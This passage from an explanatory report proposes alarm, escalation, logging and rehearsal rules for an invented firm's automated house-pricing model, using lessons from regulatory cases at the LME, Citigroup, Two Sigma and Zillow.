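The time limits depend on how much money the firm loses by waiting. If prices have fallen by a little over 6 per cent, it loses $1.75 million a day, or about $73,000 an hour. Waiting through an eight-hour night would cost nearly $600,000. If a broken data feed made every estimate 20 per cent too high and 300 owners accepted each day, the firm would lose far more, about $870,000 an hour.

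At level 3, the software should keep phoning people until someone answers. If nobody responds within 30 minutes, it should cut new offers to a fifth of the usual number. We estimated earlier that an acceptance alarm has a 26 per cent chance of indicating a real fault. At that probability, cutting offers costs about $50,000 a day more on average than carrying on, but it saves $1.4 million a day if the fault is real.

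The firm also has to keep the number of alarms manageable. On the earlier figures, chance alone would produce about 32 town warnings a year, and staff can investigate all of those. Testing 20 features in each of 20 towns every day, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would add four false alarms a day, so the results of those tests belong in a weekly report. When one fault sets off alarms in many towns, the software should combine them into a single message that gives the number of towns and the money at risk.

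Staff should write a handover note at the end of each shift that includes what managers are worried about and the figure at which to call them. Anyone covering for an absent colleague should have practised that colleague's job.

Known weaknesses need a slower escalation process. If an auditor finds that any developer can change the live model's settings, the firm should name someone to fix this within, say, 30 days. If that person misses the deadline, the risk committee must either restrict the model or record why it has allowed more time. Meanwhile, software can compare the live settings with the approved version every night and report any difference to the risk officer.

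The log should record each alarm, who received it and when, what they decided and why, and the value of every limit before and after a change. Software should fill in as much of the log as possible. The LME had to piece together its record of the price bands afterwards, and didn't tell the FCA that the bands had been off until 19 May, more than two months later.

The three cases support some of these measures better than others:

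| Element | Failure it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on the total | Citigroup's $444 billion order | Strong: the FCA found it would have stopped the order |
| Telephone calls that someone must answer | E-mails at the LME and Citigroup | Good: both firms missed e-mailed warnings |
| Trained cover and written handovers | The LME's night shift, Citigroup's covering desk | Good: regulators criticised both |
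| Easy to stop, hard to loosen a limit | The LME's price bands, Citigroup's 985 changes | Good on loosening; giving junior staff power to stop is a judgement |
| Fewer, ranked alerts | Citigroup's pop-up and monitoring screens | Good that the old design failed; the right number is a judgement |
| Deadlines for repairs | Two Sigma's models, Citigroup's old limit | Good on the need; 30 days is a judgement |
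| Automatic log | The LME's missing records | Good for investigating afterwards; less clear for preventing losses |
| Exact levels and response times | Slow decisions at the LME | Judgement, based on the invented firm's costs |
| Pay that doesn't reward volume | Alleged pressure at Zillow | Weak: allegations only |
| Protection for staff who stop wrongly | Reluctance to act | Judgement |
| Rehearsals | Untested handovers and controls | Mostly judgement |

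Even the stronger entries come from firms that failed. Regulators' orders don't show how many other firms had the same weaknesses and avoided trouble, or how much each measure would reduce losses.

Staff who follow the pause rule need protection because they will often pause the model when nothing is wrong. If pausing has no fixed cost, the invented firm should pause at a 35 per cent chance of a fault, and about two thirds of pauses made at that threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary. If the firm punishes people for unnecessary pauses, they will wait until they are nearly certain of a fault. Waiting when the chance is 60 per cent costs an average of $770,000 a day. The firm should promise in writing to judge a pause by what the person knew at the time, and should review decisions to keep the model running just as closely. It should also reduce regional managers' purchase targets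 in proportion to the days lost, and base their bonuses on profit after resale. Protection should not cover someone who ignores evidence or hides a change.

Rehearsals should test the whole path from warning to pause. The PRA's outside reviewer found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not follow orders through several of them. The invented firm could plant a 6 per cent error in a copy of its system at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long staff take to pause the copy. It could do this twice a year and test the emergency telephone every month. Even after twelve answered calls in a row, the true chance of a missed call could be as high as about 22 per cent. At that rate, if a deputy were equally hard to reach and the two missed calls independently, the chance that neither answered would be about 5 per cent. The automatic cut in offers is meant for nights when neither answers.
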